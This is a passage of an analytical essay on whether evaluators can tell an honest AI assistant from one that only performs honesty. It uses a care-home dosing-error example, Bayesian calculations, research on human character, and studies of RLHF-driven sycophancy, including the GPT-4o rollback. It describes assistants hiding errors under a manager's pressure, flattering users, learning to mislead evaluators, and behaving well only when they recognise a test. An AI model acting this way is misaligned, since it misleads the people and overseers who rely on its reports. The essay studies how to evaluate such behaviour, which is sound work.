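In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he plays brilliantly without understanding the position. A language model has learned from text in which honest people admit mistakes, and one may suspect that its own admissions copy theirs in a similar way. The comparison isn't exact, because the grandmasters respond to each new position Jones faces, whereas nobody in the training text was responding to this manager about this resident.

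In February 2026, Haas and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* about how to tell whether a language model is reasoning morally. The paper rests on a distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works. The assistant's report was a good moral performance, but it shows moral competence only if considerations such as the danger to the resident or the manager's false belief led the assistant to make it.

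Haas and colleagues call one obstacle to telling these dispositions apart the facsimile problem. Later papers describe it with different emphases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of finding out whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the problem is that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral output resembles the reasoning the output appears to express. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the concern is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

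The way someone arrives at an answer about honesty doesn't show whether they are committed to it. A nurse who recites the hospital's policy on candour from memory may be deeply committed to it, while a lawyer who reasons about disclosure from first principles may have no commitment to disclosing anything. Moral competence depends on whether the relevant considerations brought about the output. Honesty also requires stability, so the assistant could have reasoned its way to the report without being honest. It could also be honest if it had drawn on a familiar pattern, because people acquire much of their honesty by learning such patterns.

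Some evidence suggests that moral outputs can lack a stable basis. According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper discusses a case in which models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or choose from a list. A change of format is not a moral reason to change an answer. An evaluator who had seen only the brief replies might have accepted them all without learning how easily the answers changed. Newer models may be steadier, but evaluators would have to vary the format again to find out.

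The assistant's own explanation of why it reported the error is limited evidence of its motive. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites research in which a deliberately planted bias influenced models' answers, but the reasons the models wrote out didn't mention it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which examines the moral explanations of 13 language models, raises the possibility that some steps in these explanations are only patterns of style. People also give mistaken accounts of their own motives.

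Joshua May, the philosopher at Alabama who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, although future ones might. The facsimile problem alone doesn't support his view. If good moral reasoning and a convincing imitation would look the same to us, we can't tell which one a model is doing. May needs further evidence, such as the unstable answers. He also concludes, more cautiously, that people who credit models with moral expertise are assuming a capacity that researchers can't yet test for.

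### What an acceptance is worth in numbers

Underdetermination is a matter of degree, and a simple calculation with invented figures shows how much it depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose that before reading the log, an evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to be honest or to be merely performing honesty, whether from a learned rule, a habit of sounding candid or a tendency to satisfy inspectors. Suppose also that evaluators would accept 95% of logs from honest assistants and 90% of logs from mere performers.

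Bayes' rule gives the probability that the assistant is honest once an evaluator has accepted its conduct:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The acceptance has raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.51. It was nearly certain to happen either way, so it is very weak evidence of which kind of assistant the home has. The ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, about 1.06, measures the strength of that evidence. A ratio of 1 would mean that acceptance was no evidence, and training on people's approval can push the ratio toward 1 by making performances more convincing.

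| Evidence | How many times likelier if the assistant is honest | Resulting probability that it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptance | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Twenty independent acceptances | 2.95 | 0.75 |
| Twenty acceptances from evaluators with the same blind spot | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Nineteen independent acceptances and one rejection | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| One rejection | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One pass on a test that mere performance passes 30% of the time | 3.17 | 0.76 |

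If twenty evaluators accept the log independently, the probability rises to about 0.75, which we get by raising the ratio to the twentieth power. Independence here means that once we know whether the assistant is honest, one evaluator's verdict doesn't help us predict the next. Real evaluators are rarely this independent. Suppose they all take frank wording as a sign of honesty, and none of them can see what the assistant does when its work goes unread. If the first accepts the log, the other nineteen will too, whatever the assistant is like, so their verdicts add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.51.

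A rejection has a much larger effect than an acceptance, because it is twice as likely if the assistant is merely performing than if its virtue is real (10% against 5%). It would take about thirteen independent acceptances to offset one rejection. So the home should look into why the night staff rejected the log instead of outvoting them. If they are really objecting to a lack of tact, the figures above don't apply. If they noticed the assistant doing something that frauds often do, their one verdict may outweigh all the others.

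The last row shows why a better test can be more useful than a larger panel. An honest assistant would pass this test 95% of the time, but a mere performer would pass only 30% of the time. One pass then raises the probability to 0.76, slightly more than twenty independent acceptances do. A single new situation might not make a test that good. If the software kept no history of changes, for instance, an assistant that aims to satisfy inspectors would conceal its error, but one that follows a learned rule or has a habit of sounding candid would still report it. If these three kinds of performer are equally likely, a mere performer would pass two-thirds of the time, and a pass would raise the probability only to about 0.59. To bring the performers' pass rate near 30%, an evaluator would have to add situations that expose the other two kinds.

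People will also disagree about how likely a system is to be honest before it is tested. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that any such system is honest would reach about 26% after the better test, not 76%. Followers of Véliz might start close to zero, because they think a system that can't feel can't value the truth. They could still agree with everyone else about how strongly a result favours honesty over performance. Their disagreement would then be about what honesty requires, which counting acceptances couldn't resolve.

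### A thousand trials without a failure

The care home may be less concerned with the assistant's character than with how often it will hide an error. Trials can test this more directly, but a record with no hidden errors is compatible with a higher failure rate than people tend to expect.

If an assistant fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians commonly treat a clean record as surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. By that standard, *p* could be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n* before a clean record became surprising, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. An assistant that failed that often would still get through 1,000 trials without failing about one time in twenty.

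A failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 1,000 clean trials don't establish that. To bring the upper limit down to 30 failures in ten million uses, the developer would need about a million clean trials. Evaluators would also have to recognise failures, because if they miss a concealed error, they record a pass.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the uses. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 uses a manager presses the assistant to hide an error, and it always gives in. If the developer tests 1,000 ordinary uses chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none includes such a manager and the assistant gets a perfect record. It will then hide 10,000 errors in ten million uses. If the developer instead writes the tests herself and doesn't think to include such a manager, she could run a million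 trials without discovering the problem.

She would do better to run all 1,000 trials on cases in which a manager applies pressure. If she saw no failures, she could expect at most about 30 among the roughly 10,000 such cases in ten million uses. But she would have to know in advance which cases were dangerous, and the trials would have to reproduce whatever makes real managers persuasive. The variety of the trials can therefore matter more than their number, just as the quality of a test can matter more than the number of evaluators.

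### Whether people are any easier to judge

Most of this could apply to the nurses too. A nurse who reports an error may be concerned for the resident, or may only be following the rules or thinking of the inspection, and nobody can see her motives. If we call her honest based on what she does, it seems unfair not to call an assistant honest when it does the same.

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but he may only be protecting his business. Kant held that experience can never establish with complete certainty that someone acted purely from duty. Even when we examine ourselves and find no other motive, a hidden impulse of self-love may have moved us.

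Kant was writing about certainty, which few evaluators need. The psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May raised a harder problem for evaluators in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). They gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in classroom tests, games and other settings, and could detect who did. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another. The average correlation between different tests was only a little above 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So a teacher who had seen a child resist one temptation could predict little about how the child would respond to a different one.

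The philosopher John Doris used findings like these in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue for situationism. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* describes situationists as holding that most people have no stable "global" traits that show up consistently across situations, and names Gilbert Harman and Mark Alfano as other proponents. Doris allows that people have narrower traits tied to particular kinds of situation, so a nurse might be reliably honest about doses but not about her working hours.

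Psychologists have answered that a single act is a poor guide to a trait, but an average over many acts is a much better one. If children's behavior in any two situations has a correlation of 0.2, a standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.7 between their averages over ten situations and their averages over another ten. Averaging tends to cancel out the random influences on each act and leave whatever is constant in the child. Observers who see someone in many situations could therefore learn a lot about her, even if each observation told them little.

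Doris can accept this calculation without giving up his point, because a high average is compatible with serious lapses. A nurse who reports nine errors out of ten may be the most honest person in the building, but we usually expect more of an honest person than a high average, and the resident affected by the tenth error needed the report as much as the others did. So the averages support the claim that people differ in honesty in lasting ways, without showing that many people are honest in Aristotle's demanding sense.

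In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014) asked students and members of the public to rate themselves on six moral traits, and had their friends, relatives or acquaintances rate them as well. The raters agreed with the people they were rating, and with one another, about general moral character, individual traits, and the pattern of traits in which each person was stronger or weaker. Helzer and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that moral character exists.

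Agreement among evaluators is evidence, but evaluators with the same blind spot would also agree. Friends may repeat a person's reputation instead of judging for themselves. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, a study of people at work, warns that when participants choose their own raters, the ratings may resemble a letter of recommendation, because participants tend to choose people who like them. Honesty may also be unusually hard to judge. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* reports an earlier finding that raters agree more about traits that are easy to observe and less evaluative, such as extraversion. Honesty is highly evaluative, and dishonest people take care to hide much of the evidence.

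Researchers can correct for some biases. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* studied pairs of people who knew each other well, covering traits including honesty and proneness to guilt. People tended to assume that their partner's moral character was like their own. After the researchers allowed for this assumption and for real similarities between partners, agreement between people's ratings of themselves and their partners' ratings of them was still moderately high. That makes it less likely that agreement comes only from people projecting their own character onto their partners.

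Agreement between raters and the people they rate can be modest even after long acquaintance. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, the raters had known the participants for an average of 14 years. The correlations between their ratings and the participants' own ranged from 0.28 for engagement with other people's ideas to 0.47 for modesty. Squaring these correlations shows that only about 8% to 22% of the variation in one set of ratings goes with variation in the other. Some of the disagreement may come from people misjudging themselves, but the correlations are too low to support the conclusion that knowing someone for 14 years makes their character plain.

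The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who demands certainty about a machine while trusting colleagues on slight evidence. It also makes language models' unstable answers less remarkable, since schoolchildren were inconsistent too. But the evidence that people's characters are partly visible comes from observers who knew the people they judged and had seen them in many situations. Whether someone can be as justified in calling the assistant honest as in calling a person honest depends on what supports each inference.

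### What supports each inference

Other people have bodies and brains like ours, grew up among people, and respond to fear and embarrassment in ways we recognise. We know from our own experience what usually leads someone to admit a fault awkwardly, and that keeping up a pretence for years is tiring. We therefore have reason to think that a nurse who only performs honesty will eventually slip. We know much less about what leads a language model to produce the same words, and we have no reason to think it finds pretence tiring. It may have acquired something like human honesty from human writing, but similar words aren't enough to establish that.

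Long acquaintance also helps less in judging an assistant than in judging a person. The people in the study of intellectual humility had each known one person for years. The care home's staff may have used "the same" assistant for a year while its vendor replaced the underlying model several times. Even if the model stays the same, each staff member sees only some of its conversations. The vendor may hold the logs from every home, a longer record than any friend could have, but this amounts to acquaintance only if somebody studies the logs and connects them.

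Perhaps the largest difference concerns choices that carry a personal risk. A nurse who reports her own tenfold error may lose her job, and few people would take that risk merely to seem honest. An honest nurse is therefore much more likely to make the report, and we can learn more about her from it than from dozens of pleasant conversations. The assistant seems to have had nothing comparable at stake. An evaluator could give it a target, such as a low number of incidents, and see whether it reports an error that will make it miss the target. Some systems that only appear honest would find this test harder to pass, although missing a target may not harm the assistant the way losing a job harms a nurse.

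In some respects, a machine may be easier to study than a person. Hartshorne and May could not give a child the same temptation a hundred times, because the child would remember it. An evaluator can start the assistant from the same state each time and change one detail, such as who made the error or whether anyone could discover it. If the assistant fails to report the error only when the software keeps no history, she has learned something about its disposition that a nurse's colleagues might not learn about the nurse in ten years. She must also make sure the assistant can't tell the trial from ordinary work, or she may learn only how it behaves in trials.

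If a thousand homes use the same model with similar instructions, careful trials in one home are also evidence about the others, whereas one nurse's honesty is very little evidence about the next nurse a manager hires. Unusual instructions or local records can still change what a copy does, so a home that uses them needs trials of its own. The copies also share any defects, so a tendency to give in to impatient managers would be present in every home.

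Researchers can also examine and alter a network's internal workings in ways that would be impossible or wrong with a nurse. Doing so may help them distinguish different processes that lead to the same report.

How well someone can judge the assistant therefore depends a good deal on what evidence she can get. The daughter has one log and cannot rerun the afternoon, so she is worse placed to judge the assistant than to judge a nurse she has watched at her mother's bedside every week for a year. The vendor can rerun that afternoon a thousand times, with a different manager or no inspection due, and may come to know the assistant's dispositions better than the home knows its nurses'.

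## What happens when a system is trained on its evaluators' approval

The vendor can train the next version of the assistant on the verdicts of the pharmacist, the inspector and the daughter. If they then call that version honest too, their verdict is weaker evidence of honesty than their first one was, even if they judge as carefully as before.

Before training on approval, an assistant that only performed honesty would sometimes have done it clumsily, and a careful reader might have noticed. The training discourages clumsy performances, so those that remain are convincing. Honest reports can survive the training too, so readers end up accepting nearly every report, whether honest or performed. The ratio of 1.06 in the earlier calculation would then move even closer to 1.

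This also affects readers whose verdicts the vendor didn't use, since anyone who looks for the same signs of honesty will respond to the same wording. A pharmacist who ignores the wording and counts the tablets is much better protected, because the number of tablets doesn't depend on readers' preferences.

### How preferences change a model

Developers commonly describe people's preferences with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output *a* a reward, *r*(*a*), and uses the difference between two rewards to predict which output a person will prefer:

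P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))</sup>)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one output's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. The model that predicts people's preferences learns the rewards that best fit their recorded choices. These rewards reflect which output people preferred but not why, so an output may have a higher reward because it was accurate, flattering or short.

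Training then makes high-reward replies more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. The developer seeks high rewards but penalises the model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. In the optimal solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e<sup>*βr*</sup>, where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

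Suppose the assistant can send the manager either a frank report or a soothing note about a minor discrepancy, and that it currently sends the note 20% of the time. The table shows how often it would send the note after training. (The numbers are invented.)

| Training pressure (*β*) | If 60% of raters prefer the soothing note | If 60% of raters prefer the frank report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
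| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Strong training on raters' approval makes an assistant behave almost uniformly in whatever way a slight majority of the raters prefers. The assistant's initial behavior also matters. If it almost never writes soothing notes before training, for example, the training has little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often publicly available reward models favour the wrong reply. For each factual question, in which the user suggested a false answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with false answers rose on those questions as the number of replies grew, and fell on the questions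 where corrections had the higher average reward.

They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question rates the replies, because that person will tend to like a reply that repeats their own mistake. If they are right, the shift manager is a poor choice to rate reports addressed to her. An inspector who took no part in the conversation would be a better choice, though she might have preferences of her own.

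### How much of a high score is quality

A simple model shows how much a high score can overstate quality when readers also respond to other things. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 reports, and a reader's score for each is its quality plus its pleasingness, meaning anything else that makes her like it. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring report will score about 3.55 on average, with about 1.77 coming from quality and 1.77 from pleasingness. If she could choose by quality alone, the report she chose would have a quality of about 2.51 on average.

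Now suppose pleasingness has four times the variance of quality, or a standard deviation of 2. The winning report's average score rises to about 5.61, but quality contributes only a fifth of that, about 1.12. The reader is therefore more impressed than before, even though the report is worse. In this model, quality's share of the excess score always equals its share of the total variance.

Even the second winner is much better than a typical draft, so choosing by approval still helps here. This assumes that quality and pleasingness are independent. Just before an inspection, though, the manager may dislike the most informative reports. If pleasingness has a standard deviation of 2 and its correlation with quality is below −0.5, the highest-scoring report will on average be worse than one picked at random.

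Unlike picking the best of 100 drafts, preference training changes the model itself, and it keeps reinforcing whatever accounts for most of the variation in rewards. A developer who wants training on approval to improve quality can try to make raters better at recognising quality, or can have them compare replies that differ less in charm.

### What researchers have found about sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes how early studies disagreed about its source. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before preference training, and that this training neither increased nor removed the tendency. Sharma and colleagues (2023) attributed sycophancy to people's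 taste for agreement, which preference training then amplified, and this became the usual explanation.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right. They had a small language model answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and trained it with each of two reward models. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but the model's accuracy hardly improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence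 and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training behind those figures unrealistic and may explain much of the result. The software cut stories averaging about 5,000 words or word fragments to fewer than 500 during training, so the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. When the critics corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims, but they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen has replied that such cuts are common in practice and that real evaluators also lack time to check long documents. The experiment is still a warning about training a model to convince people of things it can't know, but it is poor evidence about models that could have earned approval by being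 right.

More recent measurements also challenge the usual explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy at each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. By the end of that stage, each model's score on every measure was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

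Approval may still have played a part earlier. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote many of the example replies. A small model that imitates these replies may pick up habits that people's approval encouraged in the larger models.

Yao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they were measuring two kinds of behaviour: deferring to a claim in the question and giving in to an objection. They tested 13 versions of models from five open families, most of them small. Even before any fine-tuning, a claim in the question influenced the models' answers, and it had more influence if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models without fine-tuning mostly kept their correct answers. The released versions gave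 up more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

Preference training wasn't always the cause of this either. In one model family, giving in peaked after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in another it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues, unlike Yao and colleagues, found that models without fine-tuning often abandoned correct answers under pressure. This may be because Yang and colleagues' simulated users kept arguing and eventually cited sources. Changing an answer because of a citation isn't necessarily sycophancy.

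In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences to see whether the preferred reply agreed with the user more than its rival did. Most often the two replies agreed with the user equally. Where they differed, raters chose the one that agreed more about 59% of the time in two collections and just over 52% in the third. Some of this preference was reasonable, because users are often right.

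Even a 59% preference can matter, since it is close to the 60% that strong training turned into 94% in the invented table. How the ratings were collected also made a large difference. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, raters in one collection clearly favoured the more agreeable reply. Raters in another, which sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Developers therefore have some control over what a system learns from approval, because they choose the raters and the instructions.

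Together, these studies make it doubtful that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. Evaluators' acceptance can still lose value as evidence, because an assistant that learned to please by imitating agreeable replies also produces answers they like, and their approval is little evidence of why it produces them.

### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it had to begin restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

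The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

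OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model update is better evidence about using approval to judge a finished model than about training on approval. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test in the release process specifically measured. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call".

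The experts were also judging by impression, so the episode doesn't show that human judgement is useless. They had spent a lot of time with successive models and knew how OpenAI wanted them to behave, whereas the trial mainly recorded what users liked and how they used the model. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which the company said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy a flattering reply and regret a week later that she acted on it. The shift manager could likewise give a soothing note a thumbs-up the night before an inspection and later wish that someone had told her about the sedative.

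### Learning the signs of a trait

A system can also acquire the signs of honesty without anyone rating its honesty. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing can reproduce the signs by which people recognise a trait, whether or not it has the trait. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch identified this problem, which they call the gaming problem, when writing about whether AI systems can feel.

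When an octopus protects an injured arm, its behaviour is reasonable evidence of pain, because the octopus has not read any descriptions of pain and it is hard to see why else it would do this. A language model has learned from countless descriptions of people in pain, so it could write a moving one without feeling anything. A system can game a test for a trait without planning to deceive anyone. It only has to continue text as people who have the trait would.

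Human writing also contains plenty of advice on recognising honest people. They admit a fault before anyone asks, give exact figures, avoid excuses and mention details that embarrass them. The assistant's report had all these features. Training on human writing could have taught it to produce them, and training on approval could then have taught it which ones readers find most convincing. Adding more such signs to a checklist won't help much, because the training text probably contains something similar.

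The problem is less severe for honesty than for pain, because honesty consists partly of conduct. The possibility of imitation mainly makes the features that make a report sound honest, such as frankness and a tone of regret, weaker evidence. An evaluator can give those features less weight and examine whether the report is accurate and complete, particularly where its reader couldn't have checked.

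### Recognising a test

Evaluators may try to get around the signs of virtue the assistant has learned to show by setting up situations where it would gain by hiding an error. Those situations are informative only if the assistant treats them like ordinary work. If it recognizes that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness), its good conduct in the test can be much weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

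Suppose that an assistant which only pretends to be honest would hide an error in 70% of tempting situations. If it recognises half of its tests and always reports the error in those, evaluators will see it hide errors only 35% of the time. If it recognises nine tests in ten, they will see it do so only 7% of the time. In both cases, the rate in real work is still 70%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluators' estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

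Training on approval can encourage a model to behave better when it is evaluated than in ordinary use. Developers can reward only the conduct that a person or an automated system scores, and scored situations may differ from ordinary ones in many small ways. The care home residents in a test may have implausible names, for example, or the error may be suspiciously easy to find. If good conduct is rewarded only in situations with those features, the model may learn to behave well when it detects them, even if it has no desire to fool anyone.

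Recognising a test isn't a fault in itself. An experienced nurse often knows when she is in a drill, and if she is honest, knowing makes no difference to what she reports. Recognition matters when it changes the assistant's conduct, or when the evaluator can't tell whether it does. It can also make bad conduct harder to interpret. An assistant that thinks the residents are fictional might go along with a manager's request as part of the fiction, but refuse it in a real home.

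Besides approved outputs, Zare wants evidence that a system's dispositions stay stable when someone disturbs the system, when it meets unfamiliar kinds of situation, and when its incentives change. If the system recognises that it is being tested, the test provides little such evidence, since the system may have the same incentive to behave well as it had in training.

### Whether approval can teach a good habit

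Parents praise a small child for admitting that she broke a cup. At first she may admit such things only for the praise, but many children who learn this way become adults who admit their mistakes even when doing so only gets them into trouble. Aristotle thought that people become just by practicing just acts. They usually need encouragement to start. If approval can start a real virtue in a child, it is hard to see why it could never do so in a machine.

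Measurements give this reply some support. Shapira and colleagues found that selecting replies by reward made agreement with false answers less common where corrections earned higher rewards. In one of the models Yang and colleagues studied, the rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure fell from 53.4% to 48.0% during preference training. These are modest improvements in a narrow kind of conduct, and the researchers didn't test whether they would last. But they count against the idea that training on approval always produces flattery.

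Praise works well for the child partly because her parents can see the broken cup and know that her confession is true. If they rewarded any confession that sounded sorry enough, she might learn to sound sorry, and perhaps to confess to things she hadn't done. Raters who compare two reports without knowing the true dose are like parents who can't see the cup. If a vendor gave its raters the pharmacy's list, they could check the dose, and the training would reward something closer to honesty.

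An Aristotelian will require more of such a habit than a follower of Driver will, but both should want to know whether training produced a habit of telling the truth or of pleasing the listener. A habit of pleasing the listener would fail residents whenever the listener preferred not to know the truth.

An honest assistant and one that has learned to please act the same way when the listener welcomes the truth, so an evaluator has to look at cases where the listener doesn't. She could have the assistant report the same dosing error twice, once to a manager who wants no incidents on file and once to a manager who praises staff for reporting them. An honest assistant might word the reports differently, but it would tell both managers the same facts. If the reported facts changed with the manager, that would be good evidence that the assistant had learned to please.

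Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 14 models. Each model received a message that invited it to agree with a user, either alone or after a profile of that user. When the profile came directly before the message, the models' rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A profile can be a good reason to explain something differently, but not to agree with a false claim. The increase suggests that some of the models' apparent respect for the truth depended on having no information about what the user wanted to hear.

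It would also help for evaluators to ask about an error that never happened, since an assistant that has learned to please may apologise for it. When users in Yao and colleagues' study replied to a correct answer by naming a wrong one, the released models switched to the wrong answer between 61% and 100% of the time. Qwen2.5 Instruct, one of these models, kept most of the answers it had been most confident in, so fine-tuning doesn't have to produce this weakness.

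Training may have instilled neither habit. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave an older model, Llama 2, dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. An evaluator should therefore check that trivial changes don't alter the assistant's conduct before she asks what motivates it.

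Lasting habits should also survive some further training. If the vendor later rewards the assistant for finishing its records quickly, a settled habit of honesty should keep it reporting errors even though each report takes time. Durability is a matter of degree, since enough contrary training would probably change any model, just as years in a corrupt workplace can change a person. The vendor could measure how much contrary training it takes to stop the reports.

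If the vendor tests 100 versions of the assistant and releases the one that does best, it has again selected for a high score, and some of that version's lead is probably due to luck or quirks of the test. The vendor can get a fairer estimate by retesting the chosen version on new cases that played no part in training or selection.

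## Behavioural tests that ask for more than acceptance

If a vendor retests its assistant on new cases that only ask for another report for readers to admire, a mere performer will do as well as an honest assistant. A behavioural test instead gives the system a task and records what it does. The test is informative about honesty if an honest assistant would probably pass and a mere performer would probably fail.

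A pass and a failure can differ greatly in how much they reveal. In a renaming test, the evaluator changes only the resident's name and checks that the assistant still reports the error. In a buried-error test, she hides a wrong dose among old invoices that nobody will read again, asks the assistant to add up the invoices, and waits to see whether it mentions the dose. (The numbers are invented.)

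| Test | Honest assistant passes | Mere performer passes | A pass favours honesty by | A failure favours performance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 99% | 60% | 1.65 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Buried error | 40% | 2% | 20 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

An honest assistant should almost never fail the renaming test, so failing it is strong evidence against honesty, but many performers pass it too. The same assistant might often overlook the buried error, so missing it is only weak evidence against honesty. Catching it is strong evidence of honesty, because a performer has nothing to gain from mentioning the dose. Most of the tests that researchers have built for language models resemble the renaming test. They check for something that good moral judgement requires but that a system can have without good moral judgement.

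### What most evaluations leave out

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. The table shows how many did each of the following.

| What the evaluation does | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asks the model for verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compares the verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgement of paid volunteers | 52 |
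| Asks for a justification | 33 |
| Checks consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Tests whether the model can weigh the morally relevant features | 23 |
| Tests whether the model recognises that it needs more information | 3 |
| Checks whether the justification really was the basis of the verdict | 0 |

Comparing a model's verdicts with those of volunteers is close to counting acceptances, since a model scores well by saying what the volunteers would have said. Snoswell and his co-authors also object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is often no single right answer to compare with. They would instead ask whether a system gives verdicts within a reasonable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Misreading a smudged figure would be a reasonable mistake for a nurse, unlike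 reading it correctly and writing down the figure her manager was hoping for.

### Details that should matter and details that shouldn't

Haas and colleagues, who distinguished moral performance from moral competence, also call for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. In an adversarial evaluation, evaluators try to make the model go wrong, while in a confirmatory one they look for positive signs that the right considerations govern its answers. This is a plan for future research, so there are no scores yet.

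One of their adversarial cases is so unusual that it is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. OKDiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* describes it as a man donating sperm so that his son can have a child. The child would genetically be the son's half-sibling, so a description of the case shares many words with discussions of incest. But the moral considerations are different, since no relatives have sex with each other. A model that condemns the donation as incest has probably reacted to the words. If it distinguishes the donation from incest, it may have understood the difference, or it may have matched the story to a better parallel in its training text.

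Other tests change one detail at a time. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which people usually think is wrong but accept when it is part of planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Other details that may matter include the age of the person affected, how serious a mistake would be and how the people involved are related.

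In the care home, an evaluator could write 100 pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the weekday, and another 100 that differ in a relevant one, such as whether the person asking about a dose is the resident's doctor or a stranger. Suppose one assistant changes its conduct in 3 of the irrelevant pairs and 88 of the relevant ones. Another never changes its conduct, because it sends the same full report to everyone. The second assistant looks better on the irrelevant pairs alone, even though it would give a stranger a resident's medical record.

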